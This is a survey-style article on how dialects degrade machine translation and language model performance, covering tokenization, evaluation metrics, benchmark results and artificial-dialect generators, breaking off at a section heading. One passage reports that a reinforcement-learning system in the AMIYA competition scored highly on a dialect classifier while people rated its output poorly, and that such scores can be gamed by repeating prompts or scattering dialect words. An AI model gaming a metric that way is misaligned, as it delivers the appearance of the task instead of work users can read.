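# Dialect Variation as a Robustness Problem for Machine Translation and Language Models, and Its Testing with Artificial Dialects

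## Dialects, standard languages and distribution shift

Dialects are varieties of a language used in particular places or by particular groups. Machine translation systems and large language models learn mostly from text in standard languages, such as Standard German or Modern Standard Arabic, and perform worse on dialects that their training text barely covers. Researchers measure this loss, and try to reduce it, partly by using artificial dialects, which are standard-language texts that a program has systematically altered to differ from the original roughly as a real dialect would. The work draws on dialectology, the study of regional variation in language, and on research into robustness, meaning how well a model handles input unlike its training data.

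### Standard language, dialect and continuum

A standard language is a variety with an agreed spelling, dictionaries, grammar books and a large body of published writing. Schools teach it and newspapers print it, so it makes up most of the web text from which language models learn. It need not be anyone's mother tongue. Modern Standard Arabic has no native speakers, and guests on television talk shows switch between it and their own vernacular, as Alam, Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos (2023) point out in *CODET*, a collection of matched standard and dialect sentences for testing translation.

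*Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) starts from the traditional definition of a dialect as a regional variety of a language. It also cites a newer definition of dialects as varieties with systematic patterns of variation, and the word "systematic" matters most for what follows. The border between a dialect and a language is as much political as linguistic. Neapolitan and Venetian, for instance, are officially recognized as languages, though many Italians call them dialects. Research on artificial dialects mostly ignores this border and includes closely related languages with little training data, such as Occitan (related to Italian) and Maithili (related to Hindi).

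Dialects seldom have sharp boundaries. In a dialect continuum, people in neighbouring places understand each other, but small differences add up with distance, and people far apart may not. Shim and Plank (2024), in *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?*, treat the dialects of Italy as a continuum, using recordings from 223 places. The CODET collection has sentences from 439 Italian varieties and 368 Swiss German ones. A label like "Swiss German" covers part of a continuum, and good data for one place in it may be of little use for another. For example, Joshi and colleagues mention the Aomori and Okinawan dialects of Japanese, whose speakers cannot understand each other.

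### How a dialect differs from its standard

*Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (Blaschke, Winkler and Plank, 2025) shows a sentence about satellites side by side in Standard German and in the Swiss German of Bern and Lucerne.

| English gloss | Standard German | Bern | Lucerne |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | Denn | Denn | Well |
| many | viele | vili | vell |
| services | Dienste | Dienschtä | Dienst |
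| that | die | wo | wo |
| we | wir | mer | mer |
| today | heute | hüt | höt |
| use | nutzen | nutzä | bruched |
| work | funktionieren | funktionierä | fonktionierted |
| only | nur | numä | nor |
| with | mit | mit | met |
| help | Hilfe | Hiuf | Helf |
| of | von | vo | vo |
| satellites | Satelliten | Satellitä | Satellite |

Most of the differences here are in sound, which the spelling follows, and they form patterns. Where Bern has *i*, *u* or *ü*, Lucerne often has the more open *e*, *o* or *ö*, as in *mit* and *met*, *funktionierä* and *fonktionierted*, and *hüt* and *höt*. Endings follow patterns too. Standard German *-en* appears as *-ä* three times in the Bernese sentence, in *nutzä*, *funktionierä* and *Satellitä*.

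Function words are grammatical words such as articles, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. A language has few of them, but they appear in nearly every sentence. Both Swiss versions begin the relative clause with *wo* where Standard German has *die*, and Sicilian has *ntâ* where Italian has *nella*, "in the". Content words carry the subject matter. The Lucerne version has a different verb for "use", *bruched*, while the Bern version keeps the standard one.

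Some such differences come from translators' choices or spelling rather than from the dialect itself. *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (Krückl, Blaschke and Plank, 2025) compares three Bavarian translations of "Delete all alarms". They use three different verbs, *streich*, *lösch* and *tua … weck* ("do away"), partly because the translators each translated the English separately. The word for "alarms" is the same in all three but is spelled *wecka*, *Wegga* and *Wecker*, because Bavarian has no official spelling.

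Grammar differs as well, though less visibly. For "Remind me to call Stephanie on Tuesday", Blaschke and colleagues give the Standard German *Erinnere mich Stephanie am Dienstag anzurufen* and the Bavarian *Erinner mi d Stephanie am Dienstag ozumruafa*. The Bavarian puts the article *d* ("the") before the name and forms the infinitive with *zum* instead of *zu*. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Sebastian, Basti, Wastl?!* that Bavarian also lacks the genitive article *der* ("of the") and uses *vo de* ("from the") instead. English dialects differ in grammar too. Joshi and colleagues list "I might could help you with that" for the southern United States and Australia, among other places.

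Finally, related varieties may use different scripts. *From Masked Language Modeling to Translation* (van der Goot, Sharaf and colleagues, 2021) shows an English request with its translations into 12 other languages. "I want to see" is *görmek istiyorum* in Turkish and *көргім келеді* in Kazakh. The stems *gör-* and *көр-* come from the same old Turkic verb but share no characters.

Words like these, which share an origin, are cognates. Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *DialUp!*, give the Romance words for "tree": Italian *albero*, Galician *árbore*, Occitan *arbre*, Sicilian *àrvulu*. Cognates resemble each other because sound change is largely regular. A given sound in a given position changes the same way across the vocabulary, and consonants tend to turn into similar consonants, such as *f* into *v*. Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions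 of Language Variation*, build their artificial dialects on these principles.

Few whole words in the resulting text match the standard, but many letters do. Krückl and colleagues scored the overlap between their translations on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. Standard German and Upper Bavarian sentences scored 0.27 when compared word by word. Shorter phrases from the same sentences, such as times and names, scored 0.69 when compared letter by letter. For Bernese, the scores were 0.14 and 0.58. Part of the gap is again due to the use of separate translators.

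### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The training sentences $x$ and their correct translations $y$ come from a distribution $P(x, y)$, and the test sentences and their translations come from a different one, $Q(x, y)$. A dialect mainly changes $x$, because a standard sentence and its dialect counterpart differ in form but have the same correct English translation.

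Alam and colleagues' test of robustness works even when no human translation exists. They translate the dialect and standard versions of a text with the same system and score the dialect output against the standard output, assuming that a robust system would produce the same English for both.

The assumption that only the surface changes is not quite right, because some strings mean one thing in the standard and another in the dialect. The same happens between related languages. Javanese *kaya* means "like", but in Indonesian it means "rich". *DialUp!* gives an example in which a translation model rendered the Javanese for "like some other experts" as "rich a handful of other experts". For words like these, what a model has learned from the bigger language hurts its performance.

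Typing errors and adversarial attacks also produce unusual input, but they call for different treatment from dialect. Typing errors are irregular. Someone who types *helte* for *heute* will probably get it right the next time, whereas a Bernese writer who puts *-ä* for *-en* does so consistently. Researchers imitate typos with character noise, which inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes letters at random. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for a change to the input, often a tiny one, that makes a particular model fail, so the result shows the model's worst case. Dialects are not designed to make models fail, so dialect text shows how a model performs on ordinary input.

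Unlike a dialect, an unrelated language shares few words with the one the model knows. In the data of van der Goot and colleagues, a request for a film's showtimes in South Tyrolean is *I mecht es Programm fir Silly Movie 2.0 in Film Haus sechn*. A reader of German can match *fir* to *für* and *sechn* to *sehen*. In the Turkish version, *Silly Movie 2.0'ın sinema salonundaki seanslarını görmek istiyorum*, the same reader can recognize little beyond the title and the loanword *sinema*.

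Dialects are not perfectly regular. Speakers of a dialect with no agreed spelling write it differently from one another. Real sound changes also skip some words, so Bafna and colleagues (2024) count how often each change applies instead of assuming it always does.

### Models, tokens and fine-tuning

A neural machine translation system is a neural network that translates sentences from one language to another. It learns from bitext, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. The main example in this field is M2M-100, which covers 100 languages. Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of running text. Many are then also trained on instructions, after which they can translate on request and perform many other tasks. BLOOMZ, Llama-2 and Aya-23, which recur in the experiments, are large language models. All four systems date from 2024 or earlier.

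Before any of these models processes a sentence, a tokenizer splits the text into subword tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, show that Llama-2's tokenizer keeps Standard German *heute* as one token but splits the South Tyrolean *heinte* into *he* and *inte*. Neither piece means "today", so a small change in spelling can remove a familiar unit from the model's input.

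Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to do this while training far fewer parameters. It keeps each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with $W + BA$. The matrices in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 are typically 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers each, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 at rank 8. Srivastava and Chiang use LoRA, and so does *DialUp!*.

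In this field, "zero-shot" means that the model gets no training data in the dialect. For instance, Srivastava and Chiang train their classifiers only on standard text, then test them on both standard and dialect text. Elsewhere, the term often means a prompt without worked examples. It is hard to confirm that a model has seen no dialect examples in training, because large web collections contain small amounts of uncatalogued dialect text. The training data of mBERT, a widely used multilingual model, includes the Bavarian Wikipedia.

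### BLEU, chrF and COMET

BLEU scores a translation by how many short word sequences it has in common with a human reference translation. For each length $n$ from 1 to 4, $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU combines the four shares and lowers the score if the output, of length $c$, is shorter than the reference, of length $r$:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{1 - r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

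One example in the 2024 paper by Bafna and colleagues has the reference "The satellite was sent into space by a rocket" and a model output with "orbit" in place of "space". Eight of the nine words match, so $p_1 = 8/9$. Every longer sequence that contains the wrong word also fails to match, so $p_2 = 6/8$, $p_3 = 4/7$ and $p_4 = 2/6$. The output and the reference are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score is $(8/63)^{1/4}$, or 59.7 on a scale of 0 to 100.

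chrF does the same kind of counting with sequences of one to six characters. It averages the share of the output's sequences found in the reference (precision) and the share of the reference's sequences found in the output (recall), then combines the two, normally with more weight on recall. In the satellite example, ignoring spaces, the two are equal and chrF comes to 78.0. It is higher than BLEU because a wrong word damages fewer of the sequences, and a word with only its ending wrong would lose less still. That makes chrF handy for comparing a dialect directly with its standard, which is one of the uses *DialUp!* has for it.

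Both scores measure overlap, so a good translation can score low because it is worded differently. Shim and Plank give two equally good Italian ways of saying that one milks twice a day, *Si munge due volte al giorno* and *Si munge due volte ogni giorno*. Scoring one against the other gives a BLEU of 53.7, lower than for the sentence with the satellite in the wrong place. Single short sentences exaggerate the problem, and BLEU is meant for whole test sets. To reduce this effect, Shim and Plank had a language model write ten extra references for each sentence.

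COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It scores a translation by looking at it together with the source sentence and the reference, and it can score a paraphrase well. But a source in dialect may fall outside COMET's training data, so it makes sense to report COMET next to an overlap score. Bafna and colleagues do so in *DialUp!* and find the same trends in both.

### Artificial dialects for testing and for training

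Real dialects are hard to use as test material, according to Bafna and colleagues (2024), because many have no test data, few standard languages have enough documented relatives at graded distances to show a trend, and a model's training text may already contain traces of a dialect. Artificial dialects avoid these problems. The researcher knows exactly which sounds, endings or words the program changed and can set how many, and the correct answers carry over from the standard-language test. Researchers can therefore convert any existing test set into as many artificial dialects as they need.

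The same text can also serve as training data. *DialUp!* starts from bitext that pairs a standard language such as Italian with English, and alters only the Italian side. For example, *Paul accetta con riluttanza*, "Paul reluctantly accepts", becomes *Paul acceddu gen riluttanza*. Fine-tuning on many such pairs trains a model to produce the same translation from many different spellings, without using any real dialect sentences.

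## How models trained on a standard language fail on real dialects

### Broken words

The problem starts when the tokenizer splits a dialect spelling, as it splits the South Tyrolean *heinte* (standard German *heute*, "today") into *he* and *inte*. Each token has its own learned vector. The vector for *heute* is learned from many German sentences about today, whereas *he* and *inte* also occur inside unrelated words, so their vectors carry no particular meaning. Models do combine pieces into meanings when they process rare standard words, but they learned those combinations from text in which the dialect spelling hardly ever occurred.

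In August 2026, Srivastava and Chiang counted tokens in matched standard and dialect sentences, using the tokenizer of Llama-2, a model from 2023.

| Language | Tokens per word, standard | Tokens per word, dialect | Characters per token, standard | Characters per token, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.78 | 1.88 | 3.29 | 2.82 |
| Italian | 1.82 | 2.14 | 3.12 | 2.58 |
| Arabic | 5.43 | 5.46 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

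Italian dialect words take about 18% more tokens than standard ones and German dialect words about 6% more, and the tokens are shorter. In Arabic, token count and length barely change. The tokenizer already splits Modern Standard Arabic into little more than single letters, so dialect spellings can't be split much further. The similar counts are therefore not evidence that Arabic dialects are easy for the model.

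Newer tokenizers have the same problem to a smaller degree. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared seven tokenizers, from BERT's to GPT-5's, on tweets in African American Vernacular English and their rewrites in Standard American English. The dialect took 0.07 more tokens per word on average. The gap seems to have shrunk a little over the years, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (Vico and Libovický, 2026) studied Piedmontese, a language of north-western Italy, and divided the number of tokens in a sentence by the number in its translation. Piedmontese had a worse ratio than the other languages compared, and the tokenizers of closed commercial models did no better than those of open ones.

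Many providers charge by the token, so extra tokens cost money. They also take up space in the context window, which limits how much text a model can process at once. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) discusses both problems and cites earlier work in which the share of split words strongly predicted how badly a model would do on a related variety.

To test whether splitting causes the gap in accuracy or only predicts it, Yang made nine models from the Llama-3, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 families, with up to 12 billion parameters, process both versions of each question one character at a time. If splitting at the time of use caused the gap, the gap should have closed. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The models were trained on ordinary subword tokens, however, so splitting during training may still be the cause.

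Token counts also don't capture all of the difficulty. Yang's tests included English texts that a rule-based program had converted into five dialects. The Indian and Singaporean versions took fewer tokens than the standard originals. Yet their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each token is under the model, was the highest of the five, at about 4 and 5 times that of the standard text, compared with 3 times for African American Vernacular English. A sentence made of common words in an uncommon order or with uncommon omissions can take few tokens and still be hard to predict.

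### From broken words to wrong translations

Bafna and colleagues had BLOOMZ translate 70 sentences into English from Awadhi, a close relative of Hindi spoken in northern India. They sorted the results by hand and noted which difference from Hindi had caused each failure.

| Outcome | Sentences | Differences from Hindi that caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27 | none |
| Partly correct | 17 | endings (7), endings with function words (7), content words (2), sounds (1) |
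| Garbled | 5 | endings with function words (5) |
| Broken | 19 | endings with function words (16), content words (3) |
| Hallucinated | 2 | function words (2) |

BLOOMZ got 39% of the sentences right, a fair result for a language it was not meant to cover. Changed endings alone never ruined a sentence, but they usually made the model get the tense or person wrong, so that "I go" might become "he went". The model did much worse when endings and function words changed close together, and this combination accounts for 21 of the 24 garbled or broken translations. A likely reason is that endings and function words carry overlapping information about who does what to whom, so the model can often recover one from the other, but not when both are unfamiliar.

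In the 19 "broken" cases, the model produced garbage ten times, lost the keywords six times, repeated the Awadhi input twice, and gave no translation once. Content words completely different from the Hindi ones were rare in the sample, because Awadhi shares most of its vocabulary with Hindi, but they seriously damaged the translations.

Bafna and colleagues saw the same behaviour in more detail in translations from artificial dialects. When BLOOMZ met an unknown content word, it sometimes guessed the meaning from context, sometimes left the word untranslated in the English sentence, and sometimes skipped it and translated the rest. With unknown function words, it tended to translate the nouns correctly but get the relations between them wrong. For example, an Indonesian sentence said that a couple may choose to make an adoption plan for their baby. After the program had changed only the function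 words, the translation was "The couple decided to adopt a baby", which is fluent and plausible but means nearly the opposite. Changing a few endings and one consonant in a Hindi sentence about staying awake all through Easter night led to a translation in which Easter was celebrated "with a full moon".

Errors like these are worse for users than garbled output because users can't detect them from the English alone. It is unknown how common they are in general. The Awadhi study covers one language pair and one model, which is now several years old, and the researchers inferred the causes from their own reading of each sentence.

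### The gap in 2023 and 2024

The largest survey of the gap is a collection of existing test sets that Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*, assembled for 281 varieties and ten tasks. They grouped the varieties into 40 clusters, each consisting of a well-resourced language and its relatives, and expressed the loss as a relative gap:

$$G(u, v) = \frac{S(u) - S(v)}{S(u)}$$

$S(u)$ is a system's score on the baseline variety, usually the standard, and $S(v)$ is its score on the dialect. Performance degradation, the measure that Bafna and colleagues use, subtracts the score expected from guessing, but the relative gap does not. On a test with four answer options, where guessing would score 25%, a model that drops from 85% to 55% has a relative gap of 35% but a performance degradation of 50%.

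Faisal and colleagues trained the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R only on English examples, then tested them on other languages and dialects. On average, the models scored lower on nonstandard varieties than on the standard language of the same cluster, by 6.7% in part-of-speech tagging, 12.5% in topic classification, 15.7% in parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which) and 22.3% in recognizing names. Kurdish had the widest gaps in topic classification (60.6%) and name recognition (78.2%). The models did far better on Northern Kurdish, which is mostly written in Latin letters, than on the other Kurdish varieties.

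A single cluster can distort these averages. After further training on one variety per cluster, the Sorbian languages of eastern Germany showed a gap in name recognition of −1,163%. The gap is negative because the smaller variety scored many times higher than the one used as the standard, and it is so large because the difference is divided by the standard's score, which was close to zero. This cluster alone pulls the average for the whole task below zero.

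The translation tests used NLLB, Meta's system for about 200 languages. Its average BLEU score over 73 varieties was 25.2. It did best on the Arabic of Riyadh, at 43.1, and worst on Sakha, a Turkic language of Siberia, at 2.5. Swiss German scored higher in the north of Switzerland, nearer to Germany, as one would expect of a dialect continuum. Because human translations were scarce, the scores were computed with the method of Alam and colleagues, which uses NLLB's own output for the standard variety as the reference. They therefore measure consistency more than quality.

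Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, studied what predicts the gap. They ran NLLB, Google's translation system and the smaller OpusMT on 30 dialects of seven languages. They expressed each dialect's BLEU score as a percentage of the best-scoring dialect's and correlated it with characteristics of the dialect and its speakers. Similarity of vocabulary to the best-scoring dialect was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.69 for translation into English, which accounts for about half of the variation. Income per head had a correlation of 0.31, and population size and human development had almost none. A dialect with many prosperous speakers may therefore be translated no better than one with few poor speakers if both are equally far from the standard. This is consistent with models having been trained on little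 text in any dialect and relying on its resemblance to the standard.

Scores also fell more steeply when systems translated into a dialect than out of it, and the correlation with vocabulary was weaker in that direction, at 0.48. Systems that did better on the standard language lost more on the dialects, most clearly in Finnish, so progress on standard languages seemed to be widening the gap.

### How newer models do

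Results from 2026 mostly suggest the opposite. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) took 400 items from standard Vietnamese tests in emotion recognition, inference, question answering and multiple-choice reading. Speakers from six dialect regions rewrote each item, giving 2,400 dialect versions with the same correct answers. They changed only the part that a user would write. In question answering, for instance, they put the question in dialect and left the passage with the answer in standard Vietnamese.

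Ten models scored 2.82 points lower on average on Vietnamese dialects than on the written standard, where their mean score was about 62. Scores on Northern Vietnamese, on which the standard is based, were 0.42 points higher than on the standard, while scores on the dialects between Quảng Bình and Huế in central Vietnam were 6.17 points lower. The largest loss was in question answering, where scores on these central dialects fell by 9.76 points. On this task and dialect group, Mistral 7B fell from 54.3 to 34.4, while GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, fell from 83.2 to 81.6. GPT-4o's average loss over all tasks and dialects was about one point.

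Tran and colleagues also counted harmful flips, cases where a model answers the standard version correctly and the dialect version wrongly. These made up 6.54% of cases in the central dialects. A total score can hide them, because answers the model gains by luck can offset the ones it loses. They chose items with many words that vary by region, so ordinary Vietnamese text would probably cause somewhat fewer failures.

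The losses in Japanese look much larger. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita et al., 2026) tested translation into English from 20 dialects, using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It reports the dialect score divided by the standard score, which equals one minus the relative gap. For written input, the BLEU ratios ran from 0.73 to 0.86. The same translations had ratios of 0.90 to 0.96 on BLEURT, a neural network that compares meanings rather than word sequences. The loss therefore ranges from 4% to 27%, depending more on the metric than on the model. GPT-4o produced the reference translations from the standard Japanese sentences, so a model's BLEU score depends partly on how closely its phrasing matches GPT-4o's. The loss was mostly larger for spoken input.

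Yang's study tested the newest models on about 1,200 questions in mathematics, logic, planning and programming, each written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 91.1% of the standard versions right and 88.0% of the dialect ones. All eight models in the comparison did worse on the dialect.

The table puts some of these results on the same scale.

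| Study | Model | Test | Standard | Dialect | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | GPT-5.5 | Reasoning, African American Vernacular English | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.4% |
| Yang | Llama-3.1 8B | Same | 55.9 | 50.2 | 10.2% |
| Tran and colleagues | GPT-4o | Four tasks, mean of six Vietnamese dialect groups | 77.8 | 76.8 | 1.3% |
| Tran and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Same | 52.8 | 49.1 | 7.1% |
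| Mizumoto and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | Translation from Japanese dialects, BLEU, second sentence set | 28.0 | 20.3 | 27.5% |

In the first two studies, the strong model loses much less than the weak one, contrary to what Kantharuban and colleagues found in 2023. But a higher score on the standard questions does not always mean a smaller loss. The largest Qwen-3 model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on those questions but lost more on the dialect versions, falling from 92.3% to 87.9%. Even GPT-5.5's smaller drop raises its error rate from 8.9% to 12.0%, so a person who writes in African American Vernacular English gets about a third more wrong answers than one who writes in standard English.

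Yang also looked for the gap's origin in training by comparing gradients, the changes to a model's weights that training examples produce. If the standard and dialect versions of a question had similar gradients, learning from one would help with the other. Instead, their gradients differed more than those of two unrelated standard texts, which might explain why improvement on the standard carries over only partly to dialects. However, across all nine base models, the similarity of the two gradients had almost no correlation with whether a model answered both versions correctly.

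### Writing in a dialect

Newer models are still worse at writing a dialect than at understanding one. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) tested a range of models on Modern Standard Arabic and 15 Arabic dialects. Most translated well from the dialects into English, but many had BLEU scores below 10 from English into the dialects, which usually means the translation is unusable. The same models did well when translating into Modern Standard Arabic.

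They also rated by hand 100 translations into Egyptian Arabic from each of four models, scoring accuracy of meaning and use of the dialect on separate scales from 0 to 100. All four models scored between 93 and 97 for accuracy. For dialect, the Arabic-focused Jais-2-70B scored 98.5 and GPT-4.1-mini 96.0, but EuroLLM-9B scored only 36.4 because it tended to produce standard or mixed Arabic. This failure differs from the Awadhi one because the translations keep the meaning but lose the dialect.

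Naming the dialect in the prompt is sometimes enough to fix the problem. When the prompt asked GPT-4.1-mini for "Arabic", its Egyptian translations had a BLEU score of 6.0, and when it asked for Egyptian Arabic the score was 23.6. Even the higher score understates the quality of the translations, which humans rated 96, because Egyptian has no fixed spelling and a good translation can share few exact words with the reference. The neural metric COMET was misleading because it scored standard Arabic above the dialect. *Alexandria* (2026), another collection of Arabic dialect translations, also found that models were consistently better at translating from dialect into English than from English into dialect, and weakest on the dialects of north-west Africa.

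The VarDial 2026 workshop held a competition on writing in dialect called AMIYA, for "Arabic Modeling In Your Accent". Six teams entered 45 systems for the Arabic of Morocco, Egypt, Palestine, Syria and Saudi Arabia. An automatic score measured how well each output matched the right dialect, and a variant of chrF measured translation quality. Native speakers also rated 100 outputs per team and dialect, from 1 to 3 for doing what the user had asked and from 1 to 5 for fluency. The Moroccan results for three teams' main systems show how a system can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

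| System | Right dialect (automatic) | Moroccan to English (chrF variant) | Did what was asked (1–3) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, untrained baseline | 10.2% | 45.9 | not rated | not rated |
| National University of Singapore | 70.1% | 19.2 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| Maastricht University | 67.9% | 49.9 | 1.97 | 3.37 |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University | 56.9% | 44.9 | 2.04 | 3.20 |

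The Singapore team used reinforcement learning to favour outputs that a dialect classifier accepted. Its system got the highest dialect score and the lowest ratings from people. The organizers noted that a model can earn a high dialect score by repeating the prompt or scattering dialect words through nonsensical sentences. The other two teams' systems had slightly lower dialect scores but produced text a Moroccan could read, though on average neither fully did what the user asked. Translation into English hardly improved over the baseline, which suggests that general-purpose models already have most of that ability.

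The most encouraging evidence concerns English. In *The Hrunting of AI*, Li and de Wynter (2026) had models answer 1,000 prompts in several English varieties. Three native speakers judged each answer on six criteria, including correct dialect, sound content and grammar, and an answer counted as high quality only if it met all six. Over 92% of answers in African American Vernacular English and Yorkshire English were high quality. For the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, the rates were 95.7% and 97.5% respectively. Li and de Wynter take this as an improvement on earlier findings.

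Scores for other varieties were much lower. The average over four models was 61.2% for Geordie, the dialect of Newcastle, and 40.4% for Cornish English. A frequent complaint about the Cornish English answers was that they were in the wrong variety, such as Cornish, a Celtic language. Some of the difference in scores may come from the judges, who agreed almost perfectly on the first two varieties but only moderately on Geordie and Cornish English, so what counted as good dialect was less clear there. The study does not measure a gap as defined by the formula above, because the models gave no matching answers in Standard English. Its prompts also asked explicitly for the dialect, which users seldom do.

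Identifying an unlabeled dialect is a separate skill. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested it with conversations in varieties such as Canadian, Nigerian and Philippine English, and found that even Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 struggled. Opus 4.1 scored about 0.70 out of 1, and the small Qwen3-8B scored about 0.32.

### Why real dialects give an unclear measurement

None of these numbers is fully reliable, partly because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. Bafna and colleagues found that BLOOMZ scored 4 BLEU points higher on Galician than on Spanish, although only Spanish was supposed to be among its training languages. They called this a red flag and suspected that the Galician test sentences, or their translations, had leaked into its training data. Its scores on Occitan, Malay and Iraqi Arabic were also suspiciously high, though less so.

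Even if the test set hasn't leaked, a model may have picked up some of the dialect from stray web pages, or it may know a word from a third language. Occitan *cambiar*, "to change", looks little like French *changement* but is identical to the Spanish verb, so a model that knows Spanish can translate it. This helps Occitan speakers, but it distorts measurements of how well a model can handle Occitan using only its knowledge of French.

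Jon and colleagues could not find out whether the models they compared had been trained on their test set, and they call this a major shortcoming. In 2024, Faisal and colleagues avoided a full evaluation of large language models partly for the same reason.

Some test sets labeled as dialect are partly in the standard language, which makes models look more robust than they are. FLORES-200, a widely used set of sentences in about 200 languages, includes several varieties of Arabic. Srivastava and Chiang report an observation by Laurie Burchell of Common Crawl that the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni and Najdi versions overlap heavily with the Modern Standard Arabic version. When Srivastava and Chiang left out these three, their models' average accuracy on Arabic dialects fell by one to two points.

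Bafna and colleagues checked their artificial dialects on eight Arabic varieties, including the same three under the names Iraqi, Yemeni and Najdi. Iraqi was one of the outliers, with a good result. They attribute such anomalies to training data, but a test set close to Standard Arabic would explain the Iraqi result just as well.

The AMIYA organizers had similar trouble. They suspected that their baseline benefited when translating into standard Arabic because the FLORES dialects are close to the standard, and copying the input therefore earns a good score. Many sentences labelled as dialect in another of their sources also turned out to be standard, so they had to filter them out with an automatic measure of how dialectal a sentence is.

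Careful human rewriting avoids this problem, but the rewrites can sound inauthentic or change the meaning. In the Vietnamese study, reviewers judged 58.4% of the rewrites fully authentic and 36.6% partly so, and found that 6.5% had lost some of the original meaning. If the final checks missed some of those, part of the measured drop in performance comes from the rewriting rather than the dialect. This would matter little for a drop of 20 points, but it could account for much of GPT-4o's one-point drop.

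Most dialects have no test set, so model performance on them can't be measured. Even DialectBench has parsing data for only 40 varieties and sentiment data for only one cluster, Arabic. Its tasks also cover different sets of varieties, so performance gaps in two tasks may reflect different dialects. Bafna and colleagues could test real related varieties only in translation because they lacked data for their other two tasks.

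Where data do exist, real dialects seldom differ from their standard in just one respect. Vocabulary, sounds, endings and amount of web text tend to vary together, so a correlation like that of Kantharuban and colleagues cannot separate their effects. Changing one of them while holding the rest fixed requires an artificial dialect. If a program generates the dialect after the model is trained, the dialect text cannot have been in the training data, but the standard text it was made from may have been. If a model has memorized the Spanish test sentences along with their translations, its Spanish score will be too high, and its drop in score on every artificial dialect of Spanish will look larger than it really is.

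## How artificial dialects are built from changes to sounds, endings and words

Bafna and colleagues described a generator of artificial dialects in 2024 and reused it with small changes in *DialUp!* the following year. It alters standard-language text with four noisers, each with its own noise rate: $\theta_p$ for sounds (phonology), $\theta_m$ for endings (morphology), $\theta_f$ for function words and $\theta_c$ for content words. At a rate of 0 the noiser does nothing, and at a rate of 1 it alters every unit it can. Each run randomly draws a list of substitutions that defines one artificial dialect.

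Bafna and colleagues also released the generator as a Python package. It supports 11 languages, including Italian, Hindi, Arabic, Turkish and Haitian Creole. Users supply only text in the standard language, ideally at least a few thousand sentences.

### Sounds

The sound noiser imitates regular sound change. In one example from Bafna and colleagues, *d* becomes *t* at the end of a word when it follows *a*.

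1. It takes each letter together with the letter before it and the letter after it, treating the edge of a word as a letter. These three-character strings are the units that $\theta_p$ governs.
2. For each distinct string, it decides at random, with probability $\theta_p$, whether the middle letter will change.
3. If so, it looks up the letter's sound in a hand-made table. Where a letter can stand for several sounds, it picks one at random.
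4. It picks a new sound at random from those that share a group with the old one.
5. It converts the new sound back into the same script and makes the same substitution wherever the string occurs.

The sounds in a consonant group differ in only one or two features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. One group contains *g* and *k*, another *p*, *f* and *w*, and another the nasals, such as *m* and *n*. The vowels form a single group, so an *a* can become any other vowel. Bafna and colleagues drew up the groups by hand, inspired by the *Index Diachronica*, a catalogue of known sound changes.

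In one Spanish example, both occurrences of *que* ("that") become *cue*. The *q* in *cualquier* ("any") stays because it comes after an *l* rather than at the start of a word, but the next two letters change, giving *cualqeyer*. The program works on letters, so it imitates differences in spelling as well as in pronunciation.

In an example from Srivastava and Chiang, the sound noiser turned the Standard German question *Regnet es heute* ("Is it raining today") into *Regnet ec höuta*, while the South Tyrolean version is *Regnt s heinte*. Both change the vowels of *heute*, but the real dialect also drops two vowels and adds an *n*. The noiser mostly swaps one letter for another, so it rarely shortens or lengthens words as real dialects do.

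### Endings

The program has no grammar of the language, so it counts the strings that end content words in a corpus and keeps the most common as its endings, 150 for Hindi. With probability $\theta_m$, it changes an ending by running it through the sound noiser at a high rate, which was 0.5 per letter in the 2024 paper and 0.8 in *DialUp!*. The noiser replaces vowels with vowels and consonants with similar consonants, so the new ending has roughly the same shape as the old one.

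The program then replaces the ending in every word that has it. In a Spanish example made with $\theta_m = 0.6$, *-as* becomes *-uc*, so *tumbas* ("tombs") becomes *tumbuc* and *esposas* ("wives") becomes *esposuc*. In the same sentence, *honor* becomes *honir*, although its *-or* is only a common word ending in Spanish, not a grammatical one.

Counting strings can also break the regularity the noiser is meant to create. The package's documentation shows an Italian sentence in which *traduzione* ("translation") becomes *traduziune* and *variazione* ("variation") becomes *varieziine*. A real dialect would normally treat the two words alike because both end in *-zione*. The program probably counts *-azione* and a shorter string such as *-ione* as separate endings and draws a replacement for each.

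### Function words and content words

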